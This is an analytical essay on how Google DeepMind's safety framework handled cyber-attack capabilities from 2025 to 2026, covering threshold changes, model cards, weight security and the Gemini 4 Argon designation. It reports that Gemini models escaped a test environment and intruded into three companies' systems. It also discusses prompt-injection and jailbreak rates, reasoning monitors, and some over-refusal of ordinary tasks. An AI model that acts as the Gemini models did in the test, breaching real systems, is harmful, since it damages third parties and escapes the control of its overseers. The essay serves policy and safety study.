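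This may just be loose wording. Elsewhere in the same report, Google wrote that an alert threshold "continues to be met", which suggests nothing had changed. thezvi read it that way and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed no new alert threshold. Also, the threshold may not be a simple count of solved challenges.

There is better evidence that Google moved the alert threshold. The sentence saying that the threshold continued to be met begins with "Under the updated FSF", meaning version 3.0. An alert threshold is supposed to warn of a particular critical level, and Google had just redefined that level, so it would have been strange not to reconsider the threshold too.

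Google changed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Deep Think had reached the earlier threshold in August. In November Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the new one, because the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google still reported higher scores for the newer model on some biology tests, and no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting.

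Google therefore probably reset the cyber threshold as well, though it has not said so. The new threshold could require more than 6 of the 12 hard challenges, or it could rest on a different kind of evidence. Gemini 3 Pro was over the threshold, so a reset would not have changed Google's finding for this model. However, a model that solved 7 or 8 of the hard challenges would have triggered an alert in the spring but might not have in November.

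### The clause that lets Google update the threshold

Google has allowed itself to adjust alert thresholds since February 2025, but the conditions have changed.

| Version | When Google may adjust an alert threshold | What a response plan may include if the model is still far from the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2.0, February 2025 | If fast progress makes the safety buffer inadequate | More capability tests |
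| 3.0, September 2025 | If fast progress makes the safety buffer inadequate | More capability tests |
| 3.1, April 2026 | If fast progress makes the safety buffer inadequate, or as part of a response plan | Updating the alert threshold |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* tied the buffer to a fixed amount of effective compute or fine-tuning. The provision in versions 2.0 and 3.0 covers a buffer that has become too small, which would be a reason to lower the threshold so that the alert comes sooner.

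The newer clause first appeared on 17 April 2026, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). It applies when a model has set off the alert while still "distant" from the critical level, so updating the threshold would normally mean raising it. If Google raised the cyber threshold in the autumn of 2025, it did so at least five months before the framework explicitly provided for this.

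The clause is easy to miss because Google's list of changes mentioned only "more detail on our risk management process". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, describes six other changes but not this clause.

There is a good case for raising an alert threshold if a model crosses it while still far from the critical level, because the threshold was too low. Suppose Google set the threshold at 80 because it believed the critical level was 100, then learned from a more realistic test that the level was 150. If models gain 20 points between assessments, an alert at 80 comes several assessments too early. Raising the threshold to 130 would restore the intended 20-point margin.

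A threshold on an old test also becomes useless once every new model passes it, because people tend to ignore a constant alarm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the first set, so that set could hardly distinguish between later models. A threshold based on the second set, such as completing two or three whole attacks, would be more informative.

The argument against changing the threshold is that Google would be doing so just after a model had crossed it, when it had the most to gain. Its staff would know the model's score and might be under pressure to release the next version. Each change could seem reasonable by itself, but if Google raised the threshold from 80 to 100 after one model crossed it, and then to 120 after the next, it could use up most of the buffer without ever deciding to accept a shorter warning. In June 2025 Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly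 below" the critical levels. The phrase "marginally earlier" in version 3.1 suggests a smaller gap, although Google has not published the size of either gap.

The clause also replaced a safer response to early alerts. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model was still far from the level, Google could add tests, which would give it more information and leave the original alert in place. Google can still do this under version 3.1, but the framework no longer suggests it.

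Google could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by announcing and explaining each change, and by setting the new threshold before testing the next model. For a while, it could also report whether new models would have crossed the old threshold. None of this would require publishing dangerous details of the tests. The GovAI review found external accountability "still limited" in version 3.1, because Google does not specify when it would consult outside experts or what information it would give them.

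## February to September 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, framework version 3.1 and real intrusions during tests

Google published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, three months after the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The new model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor and, like it, reached the alert threshold, but Google judged it still below the critical capability level. Cyber was the only field in which the new model reached an alert threshold.

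The card contains much less evidence for this finding than the Gemini 3 Pro report did. Google gave a score for AI research tasks, which had risen from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, but no cyber score for either set of challenges. It referred readers to the older report for details of the tests. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set, so any large improvement would have to show up in the second set, which consisted of complete attacks and in which Gemini 3 Pro had solved none.

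Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro did "considerably worse" on cyber tasks with Deep Think mode than without it, after accounting for the cost of the extra computing. Even with a lot of computing, Deep Think showed no sign of higher capability.

Suppose an ordinary attempt at a task costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a Deep Think attempt costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker with $10 can make ten ordinary attempts, which gives a 65% chance of at least one success. Deep Think would be worth the money only where failed attempts hurt the attacker, for instance if the first one alerts the defenders. Google's second finding suggests the mode had no such advantage on these challenges.

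### Four Flash models in under four months

Google's next four main releases were all versions of Flash, its cheaper line of models. The dates in the table come from *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards.

| Model | Date of card | Full assessment? | Cyber finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | No, relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the level, after extra cyber tests |
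| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | No, relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the level, after extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Yes | Over the alert threshold, below the level |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | No, relied on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach the level |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) report that neither model had meaningful new capabilities in the framework's fields compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google still tested both models' cyber abilities because of the standing cyber alert.

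The extra tests were needed because Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 12%. Attacks also take long series of steps, so a fourfold gain on long coding tasks is a reason to expect some gain at hacking. The difference was much smaller on Terminal-bench, another coding test, where the scores were 78% and 74%. The cyber test results could have shown which comparison better predicted hacking ability, but Google published only the conclusion that Gemini 3.6 Flash was below the critical capability level.

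Gemini 3.7 Flash got a full assessment, but the cyber entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is only two short sentences. They state that the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level, and that Google continues to deploy mitigations. The entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is much more informative, explaining what experts got from the model and why Google thought this fell short. The card doesn't give the number of cyber challenges solved and refers readers to a separate framework report.

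Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash less than three weeks later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its finding on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Unlike the cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, it mentions no additional cyber testing. Google wrote that its assessments had found no material increase in capability, but did not specify whether they included cyber tests.

Google can reasonably rely on an earlier model's results if it compares the new model with the right one. Under version 3.1 of the framework, it compares each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last one it released. If three consecutive releases each gained 8 points on some scale of cyber capability, none would look much stronger than its predecessor, but the third would be 24 points above the model Google last assessed in full. Google followed this rule when it compared both 3.5 and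 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

During these months, Google also made Gemini 3.6 Flash harder to jailbreak for cyber misuse and released 3.7 Flash with further safeguard updates. A response plan is supposed to strengthen safeguards in this way before a model reaches the critical level, but Google did not link the changes to the plan it had announced in 2025 or publish a measure of how well they worked.

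### Security level 2+

Google published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026, after Gemini 3.1 Pro and before the four Flash models. The new version did not change the definition of the cyber uplift level, but it raised the recommended protection for the weights of models at that level from RAND's security level 2 to "security level 2+".

The new level adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google lists examples of what it may include:

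- teams that specialize in insider risk, with background checks and identity checks for staff who have sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- practice attacks that imitate well-resourced hacking groups
- round-the-clock incident response and active searches for intruders.

This fills much of the gap that RAND had pointed out in its second level, which does not address insiders. Google mentions preventing "unilateral access", where one person can act alone, only as a possible addition at level 3, so level 2+ relies mainly on vetting and monitoring the people who can reach the weights. In May 2024, Google had included limits on unilateral access in the second of its own security levels.

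Google acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks. It still recommends no more than level 2+, arguing, as it has since 2025, that defenders would adapt to a theft.

### A clearer process with unnamed decision-makers

Version 3.1 also organizes Google's risk management into five steps. Google first identifies the ways a model could contribute to serious harm. It then assesses the *inherent risk*, the risk before any safeguards, by testing the model against the capability levels. Next it applies safeguards and assesses the *residual risk*. Finally, it decides whether that risk is acceptable.

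Separating inherent risk from residual risk is useful for cyber. If Google mixed the two, a model could appear to be below the critical level just because it refused the testers' requests.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, says that many of these steps existed before but that the new structure makes them easier to understand. It considers the update an improvement overall, especially the stronger security. It also approves of Google keeping one framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had recently published separate documents to meet their legal obligations in California and the European Union.

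The same review called the new governance section thin. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating disagreements, but does not say who makes which decision or who can block a release. In February 2025 it was more specific, naming three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan.

### No tracked level for cyber

The most visible addition in version 3.1 was the tracked capability level, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. Flynn and colleagues wrote in a note added to their September 2025 announcement that it was meant to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". Google set one tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and another for models that can evade oversight. It set none for cyber or harmful manipulation, but said it might add more as its threat modeling develops.

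A governance body must accept the residual risk of a model that reaches a tracked level before the model can go into external use, but no safety case is needed. A model below the critical level for cyber doesn't need this acceptance, even if it is over the alert threshold.

Google's reasoning has a gap for cyber attacks. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if it has reached no tracked or critical level, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. For nuclear or biological threats, this follows from the tests, since Google has checked the model against a level for significant harm. For cyber, Google has only checked it against a level for severe harm, so a model could fall short of that level and still help criminals shut down dozens of local hospitals or small manufacturers.

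The standing alert does not fill the gap, because it is a forecast about later models. Google concluded that Gemini 3.7 Flash had crossed the alert threshold for the critical level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but had *not* reached the tracked level. The cyber alert therefore doesn't prove that Gemini models would have reached a cyber tracked level, if one had existed. It does mean that Google was already watching the field closely and had safeguards in place, so the lack of a tracked level may matter little in practice.

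Google has not explained why it left out a tracked level for cyber. It may have thought the level would be too easy to reach. Criminals already do significant damage with ordinary tools, and many public models may help them a little, so Google might have to review nearly every release. But the frequency of smaller attacks is also a good reason to have a tracked level, because it gives researchers far more data on what helps attackers carry them out.

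### How other developers draw the line

Several other developers use tiers for cyber risk, with lower tiers that trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the industry's Frontier Model Forum on 13 February 2026, compares developers' approaches, based on discussions among member companies, including Google.

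The Forum found that frameworks typically use versions of two thresholds. One is whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. These are close to the two levels Google set in 2024. By February 2026 Google had replaced both with a single level based on expected harm.

| Developer | Cyber threshold, paraphrased | What testers would have to settle |
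|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Materially helps a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Who is moderately skilled, and how much help is material |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | How much enhancement is significant |
| Google | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | How much harm would follow, and how much is severe |
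| Meta, first of three | Automates a complete break-in to a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection | What best practice is |

Meta's threshold is probably the easiest to test, since a tester can build such a network and see whether the model gets in. But it could miss a model that adds a lot of harm by helping people with attacks it couldn't finish alone. Google's threshold covers that case but requires an estimate that no test can provide.

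Google's definition also avoids a weakness that the Forum found in most of the others. Those definitions focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. The Forum also listed as an open question how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one capable group. Expected harm puts both on the same scale, at least in principle.

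But the companies have not agreed on what "significant" help means. The Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgement and that this makes their thresholds hard to compare. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rules.

### Releasing a model that has reached the level

Under version 3.1, Google can release a model at the cyber level only if safeguards on its use have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and its weights have the recommended protection or other security that Google considers adequate.

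Google names four kinds of evidence for the first condition: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have misused similar models and with what results, and what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations".

Google introduced this allowance for rivals' models in version 3.0, in September 2025, when it dropped a broader condition about what other companies did. The allowance is a factor to weigh when applying Google's rules, whereas the earlier condition could have been a reason not to follow them.

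The case for the allowance is that withholding the new model would barely hinder attackers who can already use an equally capable one, but would stop companies from using it to find and fix their own security flaws. Google limits the comparison to other companies' models, so it can't justify a release by pointing to one of its own.

The argument works well for a rival model with few safeguards. Elsewhere in version 3.1, however, Google says the allowance applies when a rival's safeguards are merely "less effective" than its own. The added risk can then be large. Suppose 100 groups try to misuse a rival's model and its safeguards stop 80 of them. Google then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 85% of attempts. If the 80 groups try again with Google's model, and their chances there don't depend on their earlier failure, another 12 succeed. The number of successful groups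 rises from 20 to 32, even though Google's safeguards are better than its rival's. The release adds no successful groups only if every group that can beat Google's safeguards can also beat the rival's.

Another objection is that every developer can use the same argument. After one company releases a poorly protected model, a second and a third can cite it to justify releasing their own. The first can then argue that improving its safeguards would achieve little, because attackers would switch to the other two models.

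The first developer to reach a new capability level gains nothing from the allowance, because no public model yet has the same capability. The allowance therefore weakens the rules mostly for companies that are catching up. Google could reduce the problem further by naming the rival model whenever it relies on one, and by reviewing the decision if that model's safeguards improve. Version 3.1 requires neither step, though Google may update its safety cases after release.

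Google applies similar reasoning to securing model weights. If an equally capable model's weights are already free to download, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. But version 3.1 also lets Google accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. A rival's poor security is no reason to think Google's is good enough, because a second badly protected model gives a thief another chance to steal one.

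### Gemini enters three companies' systems

In May 2026, Gemini models broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test, while Google was still reporting every Gemini model as below the critical capability level for cyber attack. The public learned of the intrusions in September. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google had kept quiet for months before the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

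The outside security firm Irregular was running the test. Kerns (2026) explained in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models mistakenly got onto the open internet and from there into the companies' servers. They reportedly did not retrieve any information. Google confirmed the account. In *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Moon (2026) attributed the intrusions to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

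OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents that summer. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI labs not to have reported a security lapse.

A misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked those systems. A human tester who noticed that a practice target belonged to a real business would be expected to stop, but a model instructed to hack its way to a goal may treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. Fixing the network settings would prevent this accident from recurring but wouldn't change that behavior.

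The intrusions also affect how to interpret the test scores, because models got into three real networks, which are messier than capture-the-flag challenges, without anyone intending them to. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the companies had protected themselves, and entering a system is only one stage of an attack. The intrusions don't show that Google was wrong to place its models below a level that concerns severe harm, but they are evidence about what models can do on their own against real organizations, which was the subject of the autonomy level that Google had dropped the previous September.

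Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, saw the case as exposing risks in how developers contain AI agents, handle credentials and set up test environments. Evaluators try to draw out as much hacking ability as they can, so a cyber test is one of the situations where a containment failure would do the most harm. The more frequent testing that Google promised after the 2025 alert also creates more chances for such a failure.

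Version 3.1 hardly addresses this. It lets Google skip the full assessment for a few trusted testers and describes small private releases as potentially much less risky than public ones. That is sensible if the main worry is misuse, because a few vetted testers are unlikely to be criminals. But in May the harm came from an accident at a trusted tester, and the number of people with access made no difference. Google could require testers to prove that a test environment is cut off from the internet before the model runs, and to have someone ready to stop the model.

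The framework also doesn't commit Google to publishing incidents that happen during tests, and its provision for informing governments applies only to models at a critical level. Google released its cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash after the intrusions but before the first news reports, and none of the cards mentions the intrusions.

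## October to December 2026: Google cannot rule out that Gemini 4 reached the cyber level

Google put Gemini 4 Argon on general release on 13 October 2026 and reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level for cyber uplift. It had not reported this for any earlier Gemini model.

The main evidence came from simulated attacks that a model has to carry out from start to finish. Argon completed all 12, up from five for an earlier model. Gemini 3 Pro had completed none in November 2025, and Google had relied largely on that result to place it below the cyber level.

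The set had 13 challenges in 2025, so Google may have retired one or merged two. The change makes little difference, because even 12 out of 13 would have been far too high for Google to keep citing poor results on complete attacks.

### What a perfect score shows

Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero was weak evidence against uplift, but Argon's perfect score is much stronger evidence for it, because a model that can run a whole attack alone can presumably help a person run the same attack.

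It also matters for Google's cost estimates, in which the remaining human work sets a minimum cost for an attack. If a model completes every stage, that minimum disappears, at least for attacks like those in the test, and the remaining cost is mostly computing. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Argon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, an attempt that reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million would cost $60. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a successful attack would cost $1,200 on average, the same as 12 hours of work by a professional who charges $100 an hour.

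That example leaves out the safeguards, which an attacker would first have to get past, and the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders. The second omission matters because even an unreliable model can get a perfect score by succeeding once at each attack. If Google gave Argon 75 attempts at each attack, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro, Argon could succeed in only one attempt in 20 and still have about a three in four chance of a perfect score.

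The set is also small. If the 12 attacks were a random sample of similar ones, a model that could solve only 78% of them would still have a one-in-twenty chance of solving all 12. And a model that solved all 12 easily would get the same score as one that barely solved them, so Google needs harder tests to measure Argon's successors.

There is also some evidence from real software. According to Zorz, Google says that Argon can find, confirm and patch critical vulnerabilities without human help. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, had Argon probe live web systems without seeing their source code, which is how an outside attacker usually has to start. Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialized version of the September model, at mapping the systems, finding flaws and producing evidence that someone could exploit them. It also found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models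 had missed in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information.

These results cover only some stages of an attack, but the systems were real. Together with the simulated attacks, they are strong evidence that Argon has most of the technical skills Google was looking for. They don't establish how much harm people would do with Argon, which is what the critical level has been about since September 2025.

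### What the designation set in motion

Google's framework calls for security level 2+ for the weights of a model at the cyber level and a safety case before the model's external release. When Google can't rule out that a model has reached the level, it mitigates "accordingly".

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides the evidence about safeguards into two kinds of test, each with separate parts for cyber. *Coverage* tests check whether the safeguards recognize the kinds of misuse that matter. *Adversarial robustness* tests check whether the safeguards still work when someone tries to defeat them, and how severe a successful jailbreak would be.

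A safety case needs both coverage and robustness. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. The safeguards don't recognize 5% of the requests, so 50 people get help straight away. Of the other 950, a tenth keep trying until they find a way through, which adds another 95. If Google improves robustness so that only 1% of the 950 get through, the total falls from 145 to about 60. Gaps in coverage account for 50 of those, so further work on jailbreaks could prevent only about 10 more.

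The day after the release, Colantuoni (2026) summarized Google's safeguards for the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. In Google's own evaluations, Argon refused dangerous requests, such as those to write exploit code. Google also added three layers of jailbreak protection that run while the model is in use. One examines the request and the conversation around it, another looks for dangerous inputs that seem harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can end a problematic conversation. These protections act faster than the after-the-fact review Google used for weapons risks with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Speed matters because a single answer may be all a hacker needs.

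Internal and external red teams tested the safeguards before the general release, as Zorz reported. Refusals and monitors will still miss some attempts, so Google also monitors use after launch and acts against accounts that break its rules.

Closing accounts can make a large difference against persistent attackers. If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of working and a 10% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker has a one-in-six chance of succeeding before losing the account, and needs six accounts on average. Without closures, the attacker could keep trying on one account until an attempt worked. Argon was available mainly to paying customers, and opening six paid accounts is expensive and leaves traceable records. But the calculation assumes that monitors notice the failed attempts and don't mistake them for legitimate security work.

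An attacker may not need an account. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a piece of code, and a model working for someone else reads and follows them. Colantuoni reported that Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of Google's tests. At that rate, agents that read a malicious page 1,000 times would follow the attacker's instructions about seven times.

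Google also took steps against accidents like the May intrusions into three companies' systems. It trained Argon to respect the boundaries of the systems it works in and to stop and ask for human confirmation. A monitor checks the model's actions and reasoning and can block a violation. Unlike a corrected network setting, these measures still apply when a model reaches a system it shouldn't.

Finally, Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. This could be a valuable check because officials may have classified knowledge about attackers and targets that Google lacks. But Google could have released Argon without taking part. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* called the government's testing process "largely ad hoc" and noted that leading AI labs were pushing back on it. Outsiders would struggle to interpret a favorable review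 unless they knew what the officials tested and how long they had.

### Thirteen days for defenders

Google had announced Argon on 30 September and given it first to a group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. These defenders and Google's own teams got a version without cyber guardrails. Google said that capabilities at this level required a phased release, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails using feedback from early testers.

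Removing the guardrails for defenders makes sense. Defenders often have to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, and the public version of Argon refuses to write one. If Google offered only one version, it would have to either help some attackers or obstruct many defenders. A separate version for vetted users lets it stay strict with everyone else.

The safety argument for this version has to rest on who has access and how well Google and the defenders protect the accounts, because it can't rest on refusals. Version 3.1 allows for this by treating the breadth of a release as evidence about risk. If 100 organizations have 20 users each, and attackers take over one account in 1,000 in a year, only two accounts are compromised. Google could also watch 2,000 accounts more closely than millions. But an attacker who steals one of them doesn't have to defeat any refusals, and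 employees of the defenders can misuse their own access. Google widened the program when Argon went on general release, which helps more defenders but also increases the number of accounts to protect.

Version 3.1 lets Google skip its full assessment for small releases to trusted testers, so outsiders can't infer from the start of a Fairwind release that Google has finished assessing the model.

The defenders had Argon for 13 days before the general release. A model that works quickly can find a lot of flaws in that time, but someone then has to write and test the patches, and every organization that runs the software has to install them. Google did not name the hospital software in which Argon found the critical flaw, or say whether anyone had patched it. A small clinic could easily still be running the vulnerable version weeks later.

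On the fourteenth day, attackers received a version that refuses to write exploits, so defenders keep an advantage for as long as the guardrails hold. The head start would be close to useless if attackers had received the same model as defenders, and a widely shared jailbreak would end the advantage early.

Google published the designation on the day the model went on general release, so outsiders had no chance to examine the safety evidence beforehand. This was still an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose alert became public weeks after launch. OpenAI was quicker when it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day, before the model's release.

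### Carbon and Neon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Argon's general release. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-sized model, followed on 18 November. *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, traced the release of all three models.

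| Model | Access for vetted defenders | General release | Head start | Who could use it after general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, developers |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days | Google AI Ultra subscribers, paying API customers |
| Neon | Cyber version due within days of launch | 18 November | None | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, paying API customers |

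Argon's cyber designation very probably applies to Carbon too. Carbon is the stronger model, and Google would need evidence to rule out the level, such as Carbon failing a harder test. Google also released Carbon in the same two stages as Argon. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that Carbon was more than twice as successful as Argon at writing secure code on Google's internal tests. Writing secure code is a defensive skill, but it depends on knowing what makes code insecure.

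Neon's position is less obvious. Park found in the model card that Google had adapted Neon from Carbon, so the two probably share many of their abilities. Google tested both on outside benchmarks with the safeguards off:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Carbon | Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding real vulnerabilities | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting a flaw | 54.8% | 48.3% |
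| CWE-bench | Fixing flaws | 71.0% | 70.7% |

The SEC-bench Pro figure for Neon comes from *Миллион токенов, первое место среди кодинг-агентов и $3 за миллион на входе* (Antipov, 2026), which attributes it to the cyber version. Neon was about as good as Carbon at finding and fixing flaws but somewhat worse at exploiting them. Exploitation is the most worrying of the three for uplift, but a difference of six or seven points is too small to put Neon in a different class. It would be surprising if Google could rule out the level for Neon but not for Argon or Carbon.

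Google put Neon on general release at once, with no early stage for defenders. Carbon had been on general release for eight days by then, so Neon gave attackers little they couldn't already try to get from Carbon. That argument is sensible in practice, but Version 3.1 doesn't let Google use it in a safety case, because the allowance for models already on the market covers only those of other companies. Google would have to rely on Neon's own safeguards or on a comparable model from another company. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google says Neon keeps Carbon's protections against severe misuse.

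The general version refused 1.98% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, and none of those on a scientific version of the test. If the misuse safeguards caused the refusals, they blocked about one task in 50 for ordinary users.

Google restricted only the cyber version of Neon to Fairwind. It built this version to find flaws, check whether attackers could exploit them and repair the code. By November, Google was separating users by which version of the model they received, no longer by how early they received it. This is probably more durable than a 13-day head start, because Google can restrict a specialized version indefinitely. A head start has to end, and the next competitor's release puts pressure on Google to shorten it. The weakness is that the general version has many of the same skills behind its guardrails.

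### Google's own exam

Google developed the attack scenarios with a partner, but it ran the tests and judged the results itself. No outside group appears to have published a replication. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Google's account that the simulated attacks were realistic and that Argon completed them without shortcuts.

Google's safety report has a section on independent external testing for cyber, separate from Google's own assessment of the level. External testers can catch things Google's staff overlooked, and they don't share the company's assumptions about how attackers work. But unless they rerun the 12 attacks, they aren't checking Google's result of 12 out of 12. If they design their own tasks and find that the model is capable, that makes Google's result more plausible without confirming it.

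A disagreement between Google and outside testers would be even harder to interpret. Antipov reported that Neon solved 12.8% of the tasks on SWE-sweep, a coding test, with one simple set of tools and 39.0% in Antigravity, Google's own environment for AI agents. Outside testers with simpler tools could therefore find Argon much weaker than Google did, even if both measured correctly.

A proper replication also needs a version of the model without cyber guardrails, because rerunning the attacks on the public version would mostly test its refusals. Fairwind participants have such a version, so some of them could run the replication if Google gave them the scenarios.

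Google has good reasons not to publish the scenarios. They could end up in the training data of later models, which would ruin the test, and they might help attackers or lead to another escape. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce sensitive real systems and, after the recent containment failures, shouldn't. A few trusted evaluators could still rerun the attacks in sealed environments and publish how many succeeded without revealing how any of them worked.

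CSIS also suggests that evaluators interpreting a capability explain which bottleneck the model removes, how that changes the speed, scale or expertise required, what work humans must still do, and how the capability benefits defense. These explanations would be more informative than a second perfect score. It would be much more alarming if Argon let a beginner do a month of expert work in an afternoon than if it saved a professional a few days.

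Google's incentives make the result easier to believe than most self-assessments. A company that wants to release a model without delay would prefer to find that it is below the critical level, and Google reported the less convenient result. But Google was also marketing Argon for cyber defense, and a model that completes every simulated attack is a good advertisement for such a product. Google therefore also had a reason to overstate what its models can do, though this doesn't make the result false.

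The outside benchmarks are a partial check. Google didn't write SEC-bench Pro or ExploitGym, so it couldn't tailor the questions to its models, and other developers can run the same tests on their own models. But Google ran both benchmarks itself, and they test separate skills. Even a perfect score on both wouldn't show whether a model can combine those skills into a complete attack.

### Finding or precaution

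In making the designation, Google found that its old reason for ruling out the critical level no longer holds, because its models no longer fail at complete attacks. Outsiders could in principle check this finding. Google also decided, as a precaution, to treat the model as though it were at the level while the question remains open.

The precaution can be justified even if the finding is weak. Suppose the extra safeguards cost Google and its users $50 million a year, and would prevent $2 billion of harm a year if the model is at the cyber level. The safeguards are then worth having if the probability that it is at that level exceeds 2.5%. Google could reasonably make the same designation whether the probability was 3% or 95%, so the public can learn very little from it about how dangerous the model is.

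Other developers have used the same wording. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model had reached one of its thresholds for help with biological and other weapons, and Anthropic released it under the stricter safeguards for that threshold. OpenAI's statement about Astra used OpenAI's own definition of critical cyber capability, so it doesn't show that Astra and Argon are equally dangerous. In each case the wording let the company act before it knew whether the model had reached the threshold. Waiting for certainty would have been worse, because the clearest proof that a model adds severe harm would come only after the harm had happened.

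For cyber, though, Google's tests may never support a stronger statement than "cannot rule out", even if Argon's successors also complete every attack, because no set of challenges can measure expected harm. If so, it makes sense to treat that wording as equivalent in practice to reaching the level.

The finding could still be reversed, as the one about Deep Think and weapons was. Google might build more realistic tests and find that Argon fails when human defenders respond to it. Or defenders might fix enough flaws that the same model adds much less harm, in which case the Fairwind Program would have helped move Argon back below the level. Google could make either outcome easier to verify by stating now how likely it thinks Argon is to have reached the level, and what result would change its mind.
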